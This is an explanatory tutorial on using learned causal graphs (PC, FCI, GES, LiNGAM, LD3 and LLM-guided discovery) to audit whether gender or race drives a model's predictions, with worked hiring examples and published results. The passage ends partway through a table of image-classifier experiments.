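# Using Learned Causal Graphs to Detect When a Sensitive Attribute Drives a Model's Predictions

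## What it means for gender to cause a prediction

A causal fairness audit checks whether a protected attribute causes differences in a model's predictions, and by what routes. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as gender or race, on which a decision should not improperly depend. Auditors represent the routes in a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Experts can draw the graph by hand, or an algorithm can learn it from data.

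Suppose a company scores job applicants with a model, and men average 68 points out of 100 while women average 61. Someone who asks whether gender matters to this model might have any of three questions in mind:

- Do the scores differ between men and women?
- Does gender affect the outcome, written Y, meaning what happened in the world (for instance, whether managers hired the applicant)?
- Does gender affect the prediction, written Ŷ, meaning the score that this particular model puts out?

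The seven-point gap addresses only the question about scores. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gap between groups could come from discrimination, earlier disadvantage, measurement error, a legitimate difference in qualifications, or several of these at once. The standard illustration is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) explains that women had applied to more competitive departments, and that after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than the men's. This doesn't quite clear the university of discrimination, because the figures don't show why women chose those departments.

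### Auditing the outcome and auditing the model

Gender (or any protected attribute, written A) can affect the outcome Y without affecting the prediction Ŷ, and the reverse is also possible. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, give an example where only the outcome depends on the attribute. Social class affects schooling, which affects job prospects. Work ethic also affects job prospects but, in the example, is unrelated to class. If a model predicts job prospects from work ethic alone, class doesn't affect its predictions, even though it affects job prospects.

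*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the opposite case. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but are no more likely to drive aggressively or have accidents. An insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car will charge them more. Race therefore affects the prediction Ŷ even though it has no effect on the outcome Y.

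Turning a model's scores into decisions can widen a gender gap, even if the model has learned the past perfectly. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a firm whose managers hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. With gender as the only information, the best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the firm then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from two percentage points in Y to 100 in the decisions.

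They also prove that the two answers agree for the score that minimises squared error, provided it is computed from gender and all the other relevant variables, and there are no hidden common causes. The direct, indirect and spurious contributions of gender to that score then equal its contributions to Y. Few deployed models meet these conditions, because developers leave gender out of the inputs, lack some of the relevant variables, or apply a cut-off to the score.

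A graph learned from records of outcomes, without a model's predictions, doesn't show whether the model depends on race or sex. Much of the published work on learned graphs and fairness uses such records. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) presents graphs learned from the Compas data, which cover defendants in Broward County, Florida. Compas is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk, but the variables in the graphs are race, sex, age, prior offences and actual reoffending, not the tool's scores. Zanna and colleagues likewise used recorded salary as their outcome. Such graphs may reveal something about reoffending or pay, and they may alert a developer to problems in the training data.

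An audit of the model has to include its predictions. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) put the model's prediction, Ŷ, into the graph with features that a person can interpret. The auditor then needs the predicted values but not the model's code. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) study the same question without learning a graph, by estimating the causal effect of each input on the output.

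### The parts of a causal graph

An arrow in a causal graph shows a direct effect only relative to the variables the auditor has included. If the hiring graph contains only gender and score, the arrow runs straight from gender to score. Adding the applicant's first name may change the graph to gender → name → score, with no direct arrow from gender to score. Traag and Waltman point out that refining a graph this way can remove a direct effect while leaving the total effect unchanged.

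The name in that graph is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Years of experience could also be a mediator if women take more career breaks and the model rewards unbroken careers.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, if a boom in one city gives its residents both longer work histories and better references, the two will be correlated across all applicants. Few variables in a hiring graph could cause an applicant's gender, and Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes not to be confounded with the outcome. Confounding tends to occur between a mediator and the score instead.

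A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Holding a mediator or a confounder fixed blocks the association that runs through it, but holding a collider fixed, or selecting cases by its value, can create an association between its causes. Imagine managers who shortlisted men with ordinary test marks but women only with excellent ones. Being shortlisted then has two causes, gender and marks. An analyst who receives only the shortlist will find that women have higher marks, even if male and female applicants did equally well overall. Traag and Waltman therefore warn against controlling for every available variable.

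An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a from outside, whereas observation looks at cases that already have that value. Comparing the résumés of applicants called Anna with those of applicants called Thomas is observation, and the two groups will differ in many other ways. Replacing "Anna" with "Thomas" on one résumé and running the model again is an intervention on the name. On the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow into the name and keeps the arrows out of it.

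Some statisticians have held that only what can be manipulated can be a cause, which would rule out gender and race. Traag and Waltman reply that people reason sensibly about what would have happened had a man been a woman, but they admit that the question is underspecified and don't settle whether, for example, his clothes and hairstyle should change too. Kilbertus and colleagues separate the attribute from the things that reveal it, such as a name or a photograph, which an auditor can change. This is convenient for auditing a model, because the model only ever receives such things. However, a test that changes a name measures the effect of that name rather than of gender as a whole.

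### How a model can depend on gender it never receives

A proxy is a variable that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. Because of proxies, a model's predictions can still depend on gender after the gender column is deleted. *FairJob* (2024), which presents a dataset of job advertisements, shows this with two graphs, where A is gender, X is the remaining features and Ŷ is the prediction. The model can learn A → Ŷ when gender is an input, and it can still learn A → X → Ŷ when gender is removed.

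Deleting a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs can even make its predictions depend on that attribute. In a linear version of the red-car example, Kusner and colleagues show that a model given both race and car colour can subtract the part of colour that race explains, leaving only aggressiveness. Without race as an input, the model can't make this correction, so its prediction depends on race.

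The best-known real case is a résumé screener that Amazon built and then dropped. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it had learned from past hiring, mostly of men, to mark down terms and experiences more common among women. The paper also reports an experiment that shows how subtle a proxy can be. The researchers paired each of 30 anonymised profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, then had several language models write a résumé for every pair, 1,200 per model, with only the name varying. They then removed names and personal details and neutralised gendered German nouns, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. A simple classifier using word frequencies could still reliably tell the "male" résumés from the "female" ones. The traces of gender lay in the choice between formally neutral synonyms. Ethnicity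 left only weak traces.

That experiment shows that gender can be recovered from the text, but not that a screener uses it. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) comes closer to that question. Yu, Park and Moon built 60,884 synthetic résumés from US population statistics and had language and vision-language models score them for five occupations. In 80 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, the résumé did not state gender or race and had no photograph. They found a direct effect of the attribute in 49 of these. A model that sees only a résumé can respond to gender only through something on the page, so the effect is direct only relative to the mediators as the researchers coded them. Because they merged the values of variables with many categories, some of what a particular first name conveys may have been counted in the direct effect. The dependence on gender or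 race would be real either way, but whether it is labelled direct depends on the coding.

The effects do not always favour men. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that language models scored women 0.139 points higher, and that redacting the name removed 0.135 of those points, which is nearly all of the effect. But the male and female versions differed only in the name, so this design could not have detected any subtler proxy for gender.

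Researchers don't agree on what makes a variable a proxy in the objectionable sense. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) finds definitions that turn on statistical association, on causal effect and on intention, and concludes that no single one is clearly right. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that the attribute affects and that the analyst has chosen to label a proxy. A predictor is then free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy P from outside makes no difference to the distribution of predictions:

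P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

The labelling remains a judgement even though the equation is exact. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hobbies, activities and languages as ethnic markers on anonymised résumés, acknowledges that a hobby may signal both the applicant's background and a skill the job needs.

### Why auditors turned from group statistics to causes

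Early work on fairness in machine learning compared a model's predictions across groups. Demographic parity requires that a model give men and women positive predictions at the same rate, and equalised odds requires that its error rates match. In 2017 several groups of researchers argued that such comparisons could not establish whether a model is fair. Kilbertus and colleagues proved a version of this claim for what they called unresolved paths, which run from the sensitive attribute to the prediction without passing through any variable that we accept as a legitimate explanation. They showed that no criterion computed from the joint distribution of the data can in general determine whether a predictor contains such a path, because two graphs, one with an unresolved path and one without, can generate the same distribution.

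The two graphs in the proof produce the same data only if some effects cancel exactly. This violates faithfulness, an assumption that many algorithms for learning graphs from data rely on. Kilbertus and colleagues think exact cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors.

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defined discrimination as an effect along disallowed causal paths. Under this definition, gender may influence hiring through characteristics important for the job, but not directly. Kilbertus and colleagues started from an earlier result by Hardt, Price and Srebro, who constructed two intuitively very different scenarios that no criterion based on observed data can tell apart. They trace the idea of path-specific effects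 to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and note that others had already used causal methods to look for discrimination in datasets.

Auditors also had a legal reason to trace how gender affects predictions. Under US employment law, as Yu and colleagues explain, a difference in selection rates is only enough to open a disparate-impact case. The employer can answer that the difference comes from job-related criteria, and the dispute then depends on the path from gender to selection. Group comparisons can also miss an effect. In 6 of the 120 cases that Yu and colleagues examined, including those with photographs, direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and left a total close to zero.

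### The steps of an audit

An audit built on a learned graph goes through six steps.

1. Choose the variables. The auditor needs the protected attribute, the model's predictions, and features that people can interpret, such as education, experience and name. Whatever the auditor leaves out can't appear as a mediator, and its influence may turn up under another heading.
2. Learn a graph. An algorithm searches for graphs that fit the pattern of dependence in the data. The auditor adds what is already certain, above all that a prediction cannot cause the applicant's features.
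3. Trace the paths from the attribute to the prediction, and judge which of them are acceptable. Traag and Waltman insist that this judgement is ethical and that no dataset can make it.
4. Measure the effect along each path. A claim that gender dominates a prediction needs the size of gender's effect and something to compare it with, since an arrow alone carries no size.
5. Test the finding. The auditor can relearn the graph from resampled data, try other defensible graphs, and, with access to the model, change its inputs and see whether the predictions move.
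6. Decide on a repair, if one is due, and aim it at the right arrow. Traag and Waltman cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the court held that the company's business needs did not justify requiring a high-school diploma. Race affected who had a diploma, and the diploma affected who got the job. Hiding the applicants' race from the company would have left that path intact, whereas dropping the requirement would have cut it.

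## How a causal graph is learned from data

Causal discovery means learning a causal graph, or a set of possible graphs, from data. Most methods rely on the fact that a causal graph implies which variables should be independent of each other, and which should become independent among cases with the same value of a third variable. An algorithm can test for these independences and rule out the graphs that don't fit the results.

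Suppose an employer records four facts about each applicant: gender, age, years of experience, and managers' rating. In this example, women take more career breaks, older applicants have had more time to work, and managers base their ratings only on experience. The true graph is therefore gender → experience ← age and experience → rating. The auditor has the records but doesn't know the graph.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

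PC, one of the oldest discovery algorithms, is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) demonstrates it on a graph with the same shape as this one. With the hiring variables, PC runs as follows.

1. Start with an undirected edge between every two variables, which makes six edges.
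2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. Male and female applicants have the same spread of ages, so the gender–age edge goes.
3. Delete the edge between any two variables that become independent among cases with the same value of a third. Men and women with equal experience get equal ratings, so the gender–rating edge goes, and the age–rating edge goes for the same reason. PC then repeats this with two variables fixed at a time, but no other edge falls.
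4. Direct the colliders. Gender and age each have an edge to experience but none to each other, and PC found them independent without fixing experience. Had experience been a mediator or a common cause, they would have been associated. It must be a collider: gender → experience ← age.
5. Propagate the directions. If the last edge ran from rating to experience, experience would be a collider between gender and rating too, and fixing it would have created an association between them. In step 3 fixing it removed one. The arrow must be experience → rating.

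PC recovers the whole graph here, but only because the records included age. Without age, it finds the edges gender–experience and experience–rating, and it finds that gender and rating are independent among applicants with equal experience. Three graphs imply exactly this:

- gender → experience → rating
- gender ← experience ← rating
- gender ← experience → rating

The three graphs form an equivalence class, so PC leaves both edges undirected. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that all graphs in a class have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders of the kind in step 4.

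More data wouldn't reveal the missing directions. Suppose experience and rating, on standardised scales, have a correlation of 0.6. Rating could equal 0.6 × experience plus noise, or experience could equal 0.6 × rating plus noise. If the noise is bell-shaped (Gaussian), both versions produce data with the same distribution. A million more applicants would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise without favouring either direction. Binkytė and colleagues generated 100,000 cases from a known graph of six variables, and PC directed four edges correctly but left the other three undirected. They point out that PC couldn't have directed those three with a sample of any size.

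### Telling the algorithm what cannot cause what

An auditor knows that experience and education don't cause a person's sex. In the example without age, forbidding the arrow experience → gender is enough to direct the whole graph. The edge between them must then be gender → experience, which implies experience → rating by the reasoning in step 5.

Auditors usually supply such knowledge as tiers and forbid any arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) proposes three tiers that suit almost any fairness audit: the sensitive attributes first, the target last, and everything else in between. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) gives an example with seven edges, where independence tests direct two and tiers direct six.

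Cohausz and colleagues tested their tiers on eight networks with known true graphs, using 500 to 10,000 cases. Hill-climbing, a simple search that adds and deletes edges to improve a score, found 58% of the true edges without tiers and 73% with them. Its wrong edges fell from 38% to 19% of the number of true edges. With tiers, PC found only slightly more true edges (55%, up from 54%), but its wrong edges fell from 33% to 22%. They applied the tiers only after PC had directed its colliders, and said that no available implementation of methods like PC accepted background knowledge. All six software packages that Averin and colleagues compared in February 2026 now accept it.

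Tiers can't direct an edge between two variables in the same tier, such as race and age. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) notes that tiers also don't affect which edges exist. They therefore won't restore an edge connected to gender that a test has wrongly deleted.

### What PC assumes

PC's output is sure to include the true graph only under four assumptions, which Averin and colleagues set out:

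- Causal Markov condition: once its direct causes are fixed, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect.
- Faithfulness: variables are independent only where the structure of the graph makes them so.
- Causal sufficiency: no two variables in the data have a hidden common cause.
- Correct decisions: every independence test gives the right answer.

Faithfulness is a particular worry in fairness audits. Suppose that women average two years less experience than men, that each year adds three points to a rating, and that managers give every woman six extra points. The two effects of gender cancel, so men and women get the same ratings overall. PC deletes the gender–rating edge in step 2, even though managers respond directly to gender. Because it deleted that edge without holding experience fixed, it then treats experience as a collider and returns gender → experience ← rating.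 In this graph, gender has no effect on ratings, and ratings determine how long people have worked.

*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) shows that PC can also misdirect arrows even when it has found all the right edges. For instance, women might favour biology and men physics, while managers rate the two subjects equally, and both above literature. Gender then affects subject and subject affects rating, but gender and rating are independent. Because of that independence, PC again makes the middle variable, subject, a collider, which wrongly points the arrow from rating to subject.

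A developer who adjusts a model until men and women get the same average score deliberately produces an exact cancellation. Near-cancellation is also a problem, because a test needs many cases to detect a weak dependence. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) reports that, at worst, the number of variables has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of cases. Doubling the number of variables could then require at least squaring the number of cases.

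### What the significance threshold does

PC takes two inputs, the data and a significance level α, as shown in the pseudocode in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026). PC deletes an edge if a test of that edge gives a p-value above α, so a lower α gives a sparser graph.

Take 400 applicants, and suppose that the correlation between age and rating, after allowing for experience, is 0.1. The usual test for continuous variables computes

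√(n − k − 3) × artanh(r),

where n is the number of cases, k the number of variables held fixed and r the remaining correlation. This comes to about 2.00. At α = 0.05 the cut-off is 1.96, so the edge stays, but at α = 0.01 it is 2.58 and PC deletes the edge. With 1,000 applicants and the same correlation, the statistic is 3.17 and the edge survives both thresholds.

A missing edge means only that a test failed to detect a dependence. An employer may look fair simply because it has few records. The problem gets worse as the PC algorithm holds more variables fixed, because the tests lose power.

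Averin and colleagues explain that a false alarm adds an edge, whereas a missed dependence removes a true edge and can make the directions of other edges wrong. PC may run thousands of tests, and most implementations don't correct for their number. In practice, α sets the trade-off between false edges and missing ones, and is not the probability that the graph contains an error.

The type of test also matters. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), partial correlation tests suit jointly Gaussian data, contingency tables suit categories, and kernel methods can handle continuous variables with nonlinear relationships. Hiring data mix categories with continuous variables, so analysts often sort the continuous ones into bins. Averin and colleagues warn that the test then applies to the bins, not the original variables. If the analyst records experience only as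 "under five years" or "five and over", the men in the upper bin may still have more experience than the women in it, and so get higher ratings. PC would then keep an edge between gender and rating, and the auditor would report a direct effect of gender that the binning had created.

### Methods with different assumptions

Several other methods relax one of PC's assumptions or replace it with another.

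| Method | What it uses | Main assumptions | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Independence tests | Markov, faithfulness, no hidden common causes | An equivalence class |
| FCI | More independence tests | Markov, faithfulness | A wider class that allows hidden common causes |
| GES | A score for each graph | Nearly the same as PC, and a score that suits the data | An equivalence class |
| LiNGAM | The shape of the noise | Linear effects, non-Gaussian noise, no hidden common causes | One graph, with effect sizes |
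| LD3 | A short series of independence tests | Markov, faithfulness, all direct causes of the outcome recorded, outcome affects nothing else recorded | The direct causes of the outcome |

**FCI** (Fast Causal Inference) begins much like PC but allows for hidden common causes. In the earlier example, a city's boom affects both experience and references. Suppose the records omit the city but include gender, which affects experience, and the referee's generosity, which affects the references. Gender is independent of the references, so by the collider rule the edge between experience and references must point at experience. Generosity is independent of experience, so the same edge must also point at the references. FCI therefore draws the edge with two heads, experience ↔ references, which means the two share a hidden cause.

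FCI puts a circle at the end of an edge when the tests can't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail. For example, gender o→ experience could mean that gender affects experience, that they have a hidden common cause, or both. Tiers help less here than they do with PC. In *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025), tiers rule out a later variable causing an earlier one, but not a hidden common cause.

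FCI can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. In the first hiring example, gender and rating are independent among applicants with equal experience. If experience and rating had a hidden common cause, experience would be a collider between gender and that cause, and holding experience fixed would have linked gender to rating. Glymour and colleagues make this argument for their own four-variable graph. FCI's drawback is that it needs more tests than PC and can become slow even for graphs of moderate size.

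**GES** (Greedy Equivalence Search) compares graphs by a score. With four variables there are already 543 possible graphs, so it doesn't try them all. It starts with no edges, adds whichever edge improves the score most until none does, and then removes edges in the same way. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

log P(data | graph) − (k/2) log n,

where k is now the number of parameters in the model and n is again the number of cases. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. All the graphs in an equivalence class get the same BIC, so GES can't direct the edges that PC leaves undirected.

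The penalty serves the same purpose in GES as α does in PC. In the example with 400 applicants and a remaining correlation of 0.1, an age–rating edge improves the fit by about 2.0 but adds about 3.0 to the penalty, so GES would leave it out, whereas PC at α = 0.05 keeps it. Glymour and colleagues note that the two methods find the same class with unlimited data. With finite data they may not, and on real fairness datasets they have disagreed about whether race has a direct effect.

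**LiNGAM** (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can direct edges that PC and GES can't, because it uses more information than the independences between variables. Suppose experience is spread evenly between 0 and 10 years, and the rating equals experience plus noise spread evenly between 0 and 10. For any amount of experience, ratings vary over a range of 10 points. But a rating of 10 is compatible with any experience from 0 to 10 years, while a rating of 20 is possible only with exactly 10 years. Errors in predicting experience from the rating therefore depend on the rating, while errors in predicting the rating from experience don't depend on experience. From this, LiNGAM infers that experience is the cause. The asymmetry disappears when the variables are Gaussian.

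Binkytė and colleagues ran LiNGAM on their six-variable data. It recovered every arrow when the noise was uniform, but when the noise was Gaussian, it returned a fully directed graph that was wrong. This failure is dangerous because the graph gives no sign that the directions are unreliable, whereas PC leaves an edge undirected when the data don't determine its direction. Standard LiNGAM is also designed for continuous variables, which is a problem for audits of gender or race because these attributes are categorical, so Binkytė and colleagues didn't apply it to their real datasets.

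### Looking only for direct causes

An auditor who wants to know only whether gender directly affects a rating doesn't need the whole graph. *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduces LD3, a method for this narrower task.

LD3 first discards variables unrelated to both gender and the rating, and variables related to the rating only through gender. It then sets aside variables that are independent of gender but become associated with it among applicants with the same rating, because these must be other causes of the rating. Next, it tests which of the remaining variables still depend on the rating when all the others are fixed, and it tests the ones set aside in a similar way. The variables that pass are the direct causes of the rating. Finally, LD3 tests whether gender and the rating are still dependent when the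 direct causes related to gender are fixed, and reports a direct effect of gender on the rating if the two are still dependent.

The number of tests this method runs grows only linearly with the number of variables. When Maasch and colleagues compared it with other methods in studies of criminal reoffending and liver transplants, the other methods ran 11 to 1,021 times as many tests and took 46 to 5,870 times as long.

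This speed depends on the table's two conditions about the outcome. LD3 can work with hidden variables elsewhere in the graph, but the records must contain every direct cause of the outcome. If managers also respond to how confident applicants seem, and confidence differs by gender but isn't in the records, LD3 will attribute the influence of confidence to gender. This requirement is easier to meet when the outcome is a model's prediction and the auditor has all the model's inputs.

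LD3 also ignores indirect effects by design. In the first hiring example, it would correctly report no direct effect of gender, even though women get lower ratings because of their career breaks.

### Asking a language model

A language model can propose arrows from the names and descriptions of the variables alone. Zanna and Sano (2026), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, combine this with statistics from the data. Their method gives every pair of variables a priority, which is a weighted sum of three terms:

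- the average of two measures of dependence in the data, mutual information and partial correlation
- the language model's confidence in its previous answer about the pair
- a bonus that shrinks each time the method asks about the pair.

The method takes the pair with the highest priority and asks GPT-4 whether the first variable causes the second. If the answer is yes, the method adds an arrow from the first variable to the second, unless this would complete a cycle. It then updates the priorities and repeats until it reaches a query limit or the priorities fall too low. The data thus influence which pair the method asks about next, but the answer comes only from GPT-4.

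Real fairness datasets have no known true graph, so Zanna and Sano built a semi-synthetic dataset from Adult, a standard income dataset. They kept its 15 variables, drew a graph with 28 edges, and generated data from that graph with noise and hidden confounding. The graph has direct arrows to income from sex and race, but not from age.

In the results below, precision is the share of predicted edges that are correct, recall is the share of true edges found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The NOTEARS and DAGMA methods treat the search for a graph as a continuous optimisation problem.

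| Method | Edges | Precision | Recall | F1 | Direct paths to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | 0.382 | Missed |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | 0.473 | Missed |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.039 | Missed |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 0.180 | Missed |
| Language model, pair by pair | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | 0.470 | Invented one from age |
| Language model, breadth-first | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | 0.456 | Invented one from age |
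| Zanna and Sano | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | 0.585 | Found both, invented none |

Zanna and Sano's method has the best F1 score and is the only one that found the correct set of direct paths. But its recall was 0.464, so it missed 15 of the 28 edges. An indirect path is lost if any one of its edges is missing, and Zanna and Sano acknowledge that the method may underestimate bias.

The method will probably perform less well in a real audit, for two reasons. First, the researchers tuned the weights, the stopping rule and the randomness of GPT-4's answers, and reported the best-performing configuration of each run. An auditor without the true graph couldn't tell which configuration was best. Second, the researchers based the edges of the benchmark's graph on published fairness research, which may well have been in GPT-4's training data. The benchmark results may therefore reflect GPT-4's knowledge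 of what researchers expect to find.

Studies disagree on whether language models have memorised the usual benchmarks. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct widely used causal graphs, and concluded from the models' success that they had memorised the graphs. *DMCD* (2026), which presents another method combining a language model with statistics, tested its model by having it complete sentences from benchmark papers and identify datasets from their variables, and found no evidence of memorisation.

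Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, object to using language models to decide which variables cause which. One of their arguments is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas in a causal graph each variable depends only on its direct causes. This isn't convincing, because any probability distribution can be written in the word-by-word form, including one that comes from a causal graph. Their experimental evidence is better. They gave GPT-4 either carefully edited background text or ordinary text from sources such as Wikipedia, and added its answers to the score in a search similar to GES. With the ordinary text, most of GPT-4's mistakes remained in the final graph. They would let a language model suggest where to search, but use only the data to decide on each arrow.

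A simpler objection to using a language model in an audit is that, if it sees only the names of the variables, it will draw the same graph for an employer that discriminates and for one that doesn't. A more capable model would have the same problem.

A graph can score better overall and still be wrong about the protected attribute. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, propose three complete graphs, merge the best two and revise the result. They tested this method on a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 edges, in which sex affects a cognitive score through brain volume. Its average F1 over five runs was 0.691, compared with 0.653 and 0.586 for two simpler methods of prompting the same model.

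They then estimated the effect of sex from each learned graph, using 100 cases. The verdict was wrong in 12 of the 15 language-model runs, including all five runs of the new method. In four of those five, sex had no arrows, so its estimated effect was exactly zero. This was partly because GPT-4o-mini, when told in the revision step to remove weakly justified edges, had deleted every arrow out of sex in three runs. When asked about one pair of variables at a time, it tended to make the opposite mistake, adding a false direct arrow from sex to the score in four of five runs.

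The methods that learn from data did little better. PC, NOTEARS and DAGMA found no path from sex to the score. GES's overall result was correct, but it relied on nine paths whose effects largely cancelled out, and GES gave the one true path the wrong sign.

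## Putting the model's own predictions into the graph

Causal discovery algorithms accept any variable, so an auditor can add a model's predictions to the data as one more column and learn what causes them. But many models take raw inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a résumé. An arrow from one pixel to the prediction would give an auditor no useful information, and changing a single pixel rarely changes a prediction. Sani and colleagues therefore build the graph from features that a person can name.

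### The procedure

Their method has four steps.

1. Collect the model's predictions for a set of cases. The auditor can run the model or use predictions that it has already made.
2. Describe each case by features that people understand, such as wing shape for a photograph of a bird, or gender and years of experience for a résumé.
3. Forbid the prediction to cause any feature, since a model's output can't change the photograph or résumé that produced it.
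4. Run FCI, the discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, on the features and the predictions together.

The prediction depends only on the raw input, so it has no hidden causes when the graph includes the whole input. Hidden causes can appear when the auditor replaces the input with a short list of features. Suppose a résumé screener gives higher scores to polished layouts, and graduates of expensive universities tend to have both polished layouts and internships. If the auditor lists internships but not layout or university, internships will correlate with the score even if the screener doesn't use them. PC, which assumes no hidden common causes, could then draw an arrow from internships to the score.

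Someone has to choose the features. Sani and colleagues looked for an automatic way to extract them but found none that suited the task, because such methods often produce features that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. They think human judgement may be indispensable for this choice, and even desirable in an audit.

The method assumes that the true label affects the features, the features determine the pixels, and the model computes its prediction from the pixels. This order suits medicine, where pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray. Hiring reverses the first step, because an applicant's qualifications affect whether a manager hires them. The reversal causes no problem as long as the true outcome is left out of the graph and the model doesn't receive it as an input.

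### What an edge from gender would mean

If gender is one of the listed features, FCI can return four results for gender and the prediction Ŷ.

| Result | Meaning | Reading in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| gender → Ŷ | Gender affects the prediction | An effect, but not necessarily a direct one |
| gender o→ Ŷ | Gender affects the prediction, or they share a hidden cause, or both | Unresolved without further knowledge |
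| gender ↔ Ŷ | They share a hidden cause, and gender does not affect the prediction | A reason to check how the records came about |
| No edge | They are independent once certain listed features are fixed | No direct effect found; indirect effects may remain |

FCI can draw an arrow from gender to the score even when gender affects the score only through another variable in the graph. Suppose a screener scores applicants on experience and references, and gender affects the score only through experience. As in the earlier example, a boom in one city improves both experience and references, but the auditor lists neither references nor city. Holding experience fixed does not separate gender from the score, because experience is a collider between gender and the city. If women have less experience on average, a woman with as much experience as a man is more likely to come from the booming city,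 and so to have better references. FCI therefore has to keep an edge between gender and the score. The auditor can correctly report that gender affects the score, but would be wrong to report direct discrimination.

The circle in gender o→ Ŷ means that gender is only a possible cause of the prediction, and researchers have treated such edges differently. Sani and colleagues include possible causes when they count how often a feature comes out as a cause. Zanna and colleagues treat these edges as unresolved, and when they ran FCI on the Adult income data, much of the structure around the protected attributes stayed unresolved. The same graph could therefore count as a finding under the first convention but not the second. An auditor can often argue that gender is a cause, since few things could cause both a person's gender and a model's prediction. But that argument relies on knowledge from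 outside the data, and it fails if the way cases entered the dataset has linked gender to other features.

A double-headed edge would also be odd for gender, for the same reason. It makes more sense when the "gender" column records someone's guess from a photograph. Hairstyle might then influence both the guess and the model's prediction, even if the person's actual gender had no effect on the prediction.

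If there is no direct edge, the auditor still has to check for longer paths. If there are none, Zanna and colleagues want auditors to write that they identified no race-related pathway under a given specification, not that race has no influence on the outcome.

### Tests on shapes, birds and X-rays

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Sani and colleagues first test the method on simulated images, where they know the right answer. Each black-and-white image contains some combination of a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a circle and a triangle, with random noise. Each image also has a binary label, and both bars are more likely when the label is 1. For example, a vertical bar appears in 76% of images with label 1 and 24% of those with label 0. A vertical bar also makes a horizontal bar more likely, and either a horizontal bar or a circle makes a triangle more likely. The circle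 appears in a quarter of the images, whatever else they contain.

They also needed a classifier whose predictions had known causes. They trained a neural network on 2,500 images to detect the four shapes, then a logistic regression on 20,000 images to predict the label from what the network detected. The regression's coefficients confirmed that the predictions depended only on the two bars. The combined classifier classified 77.89% of 20,000 images correctly.

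Then they left the horizontal bar off the feature list, as an auditor might by mistake, and ran FCI on the circle, the triangle, the vertical bar and the prediction. Triangles correlate with the prediction because horizontal bars influence both. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause. It joined the triangle to the prediction with a double-headed edge, which correctly implies that triangles don't affect the classifier and that something missing from the list does.

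FCI could rule out the triangle as a cause of the prediction because the circle was included. Circles affect triangles but are independent of the prediction, so the collider rule puts an arrowhead at the triangle end of the edge between triangle and prediction. The ban on predictions causing features puts another at the prediction end. Without the circle, FCI would have had only the second arrowhead and would have marked the triangle as a possible cause, like the vertical bar. An auditor therefore has reason to include some features that the model probably ignores.

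For real images, Sani and colleagues used two public datasets and trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet18, on each.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538, in nine groups of species | 240, half with pneumonia |
| Features | 26, condensed from 312 annotations | 7 findings from radiologists' reports |
| Accuracy on test images | 86.57% | 74.55% |
| Bootstrap samples | 50 | 100 |
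| Significance level α | 0.05 | 0.01 |
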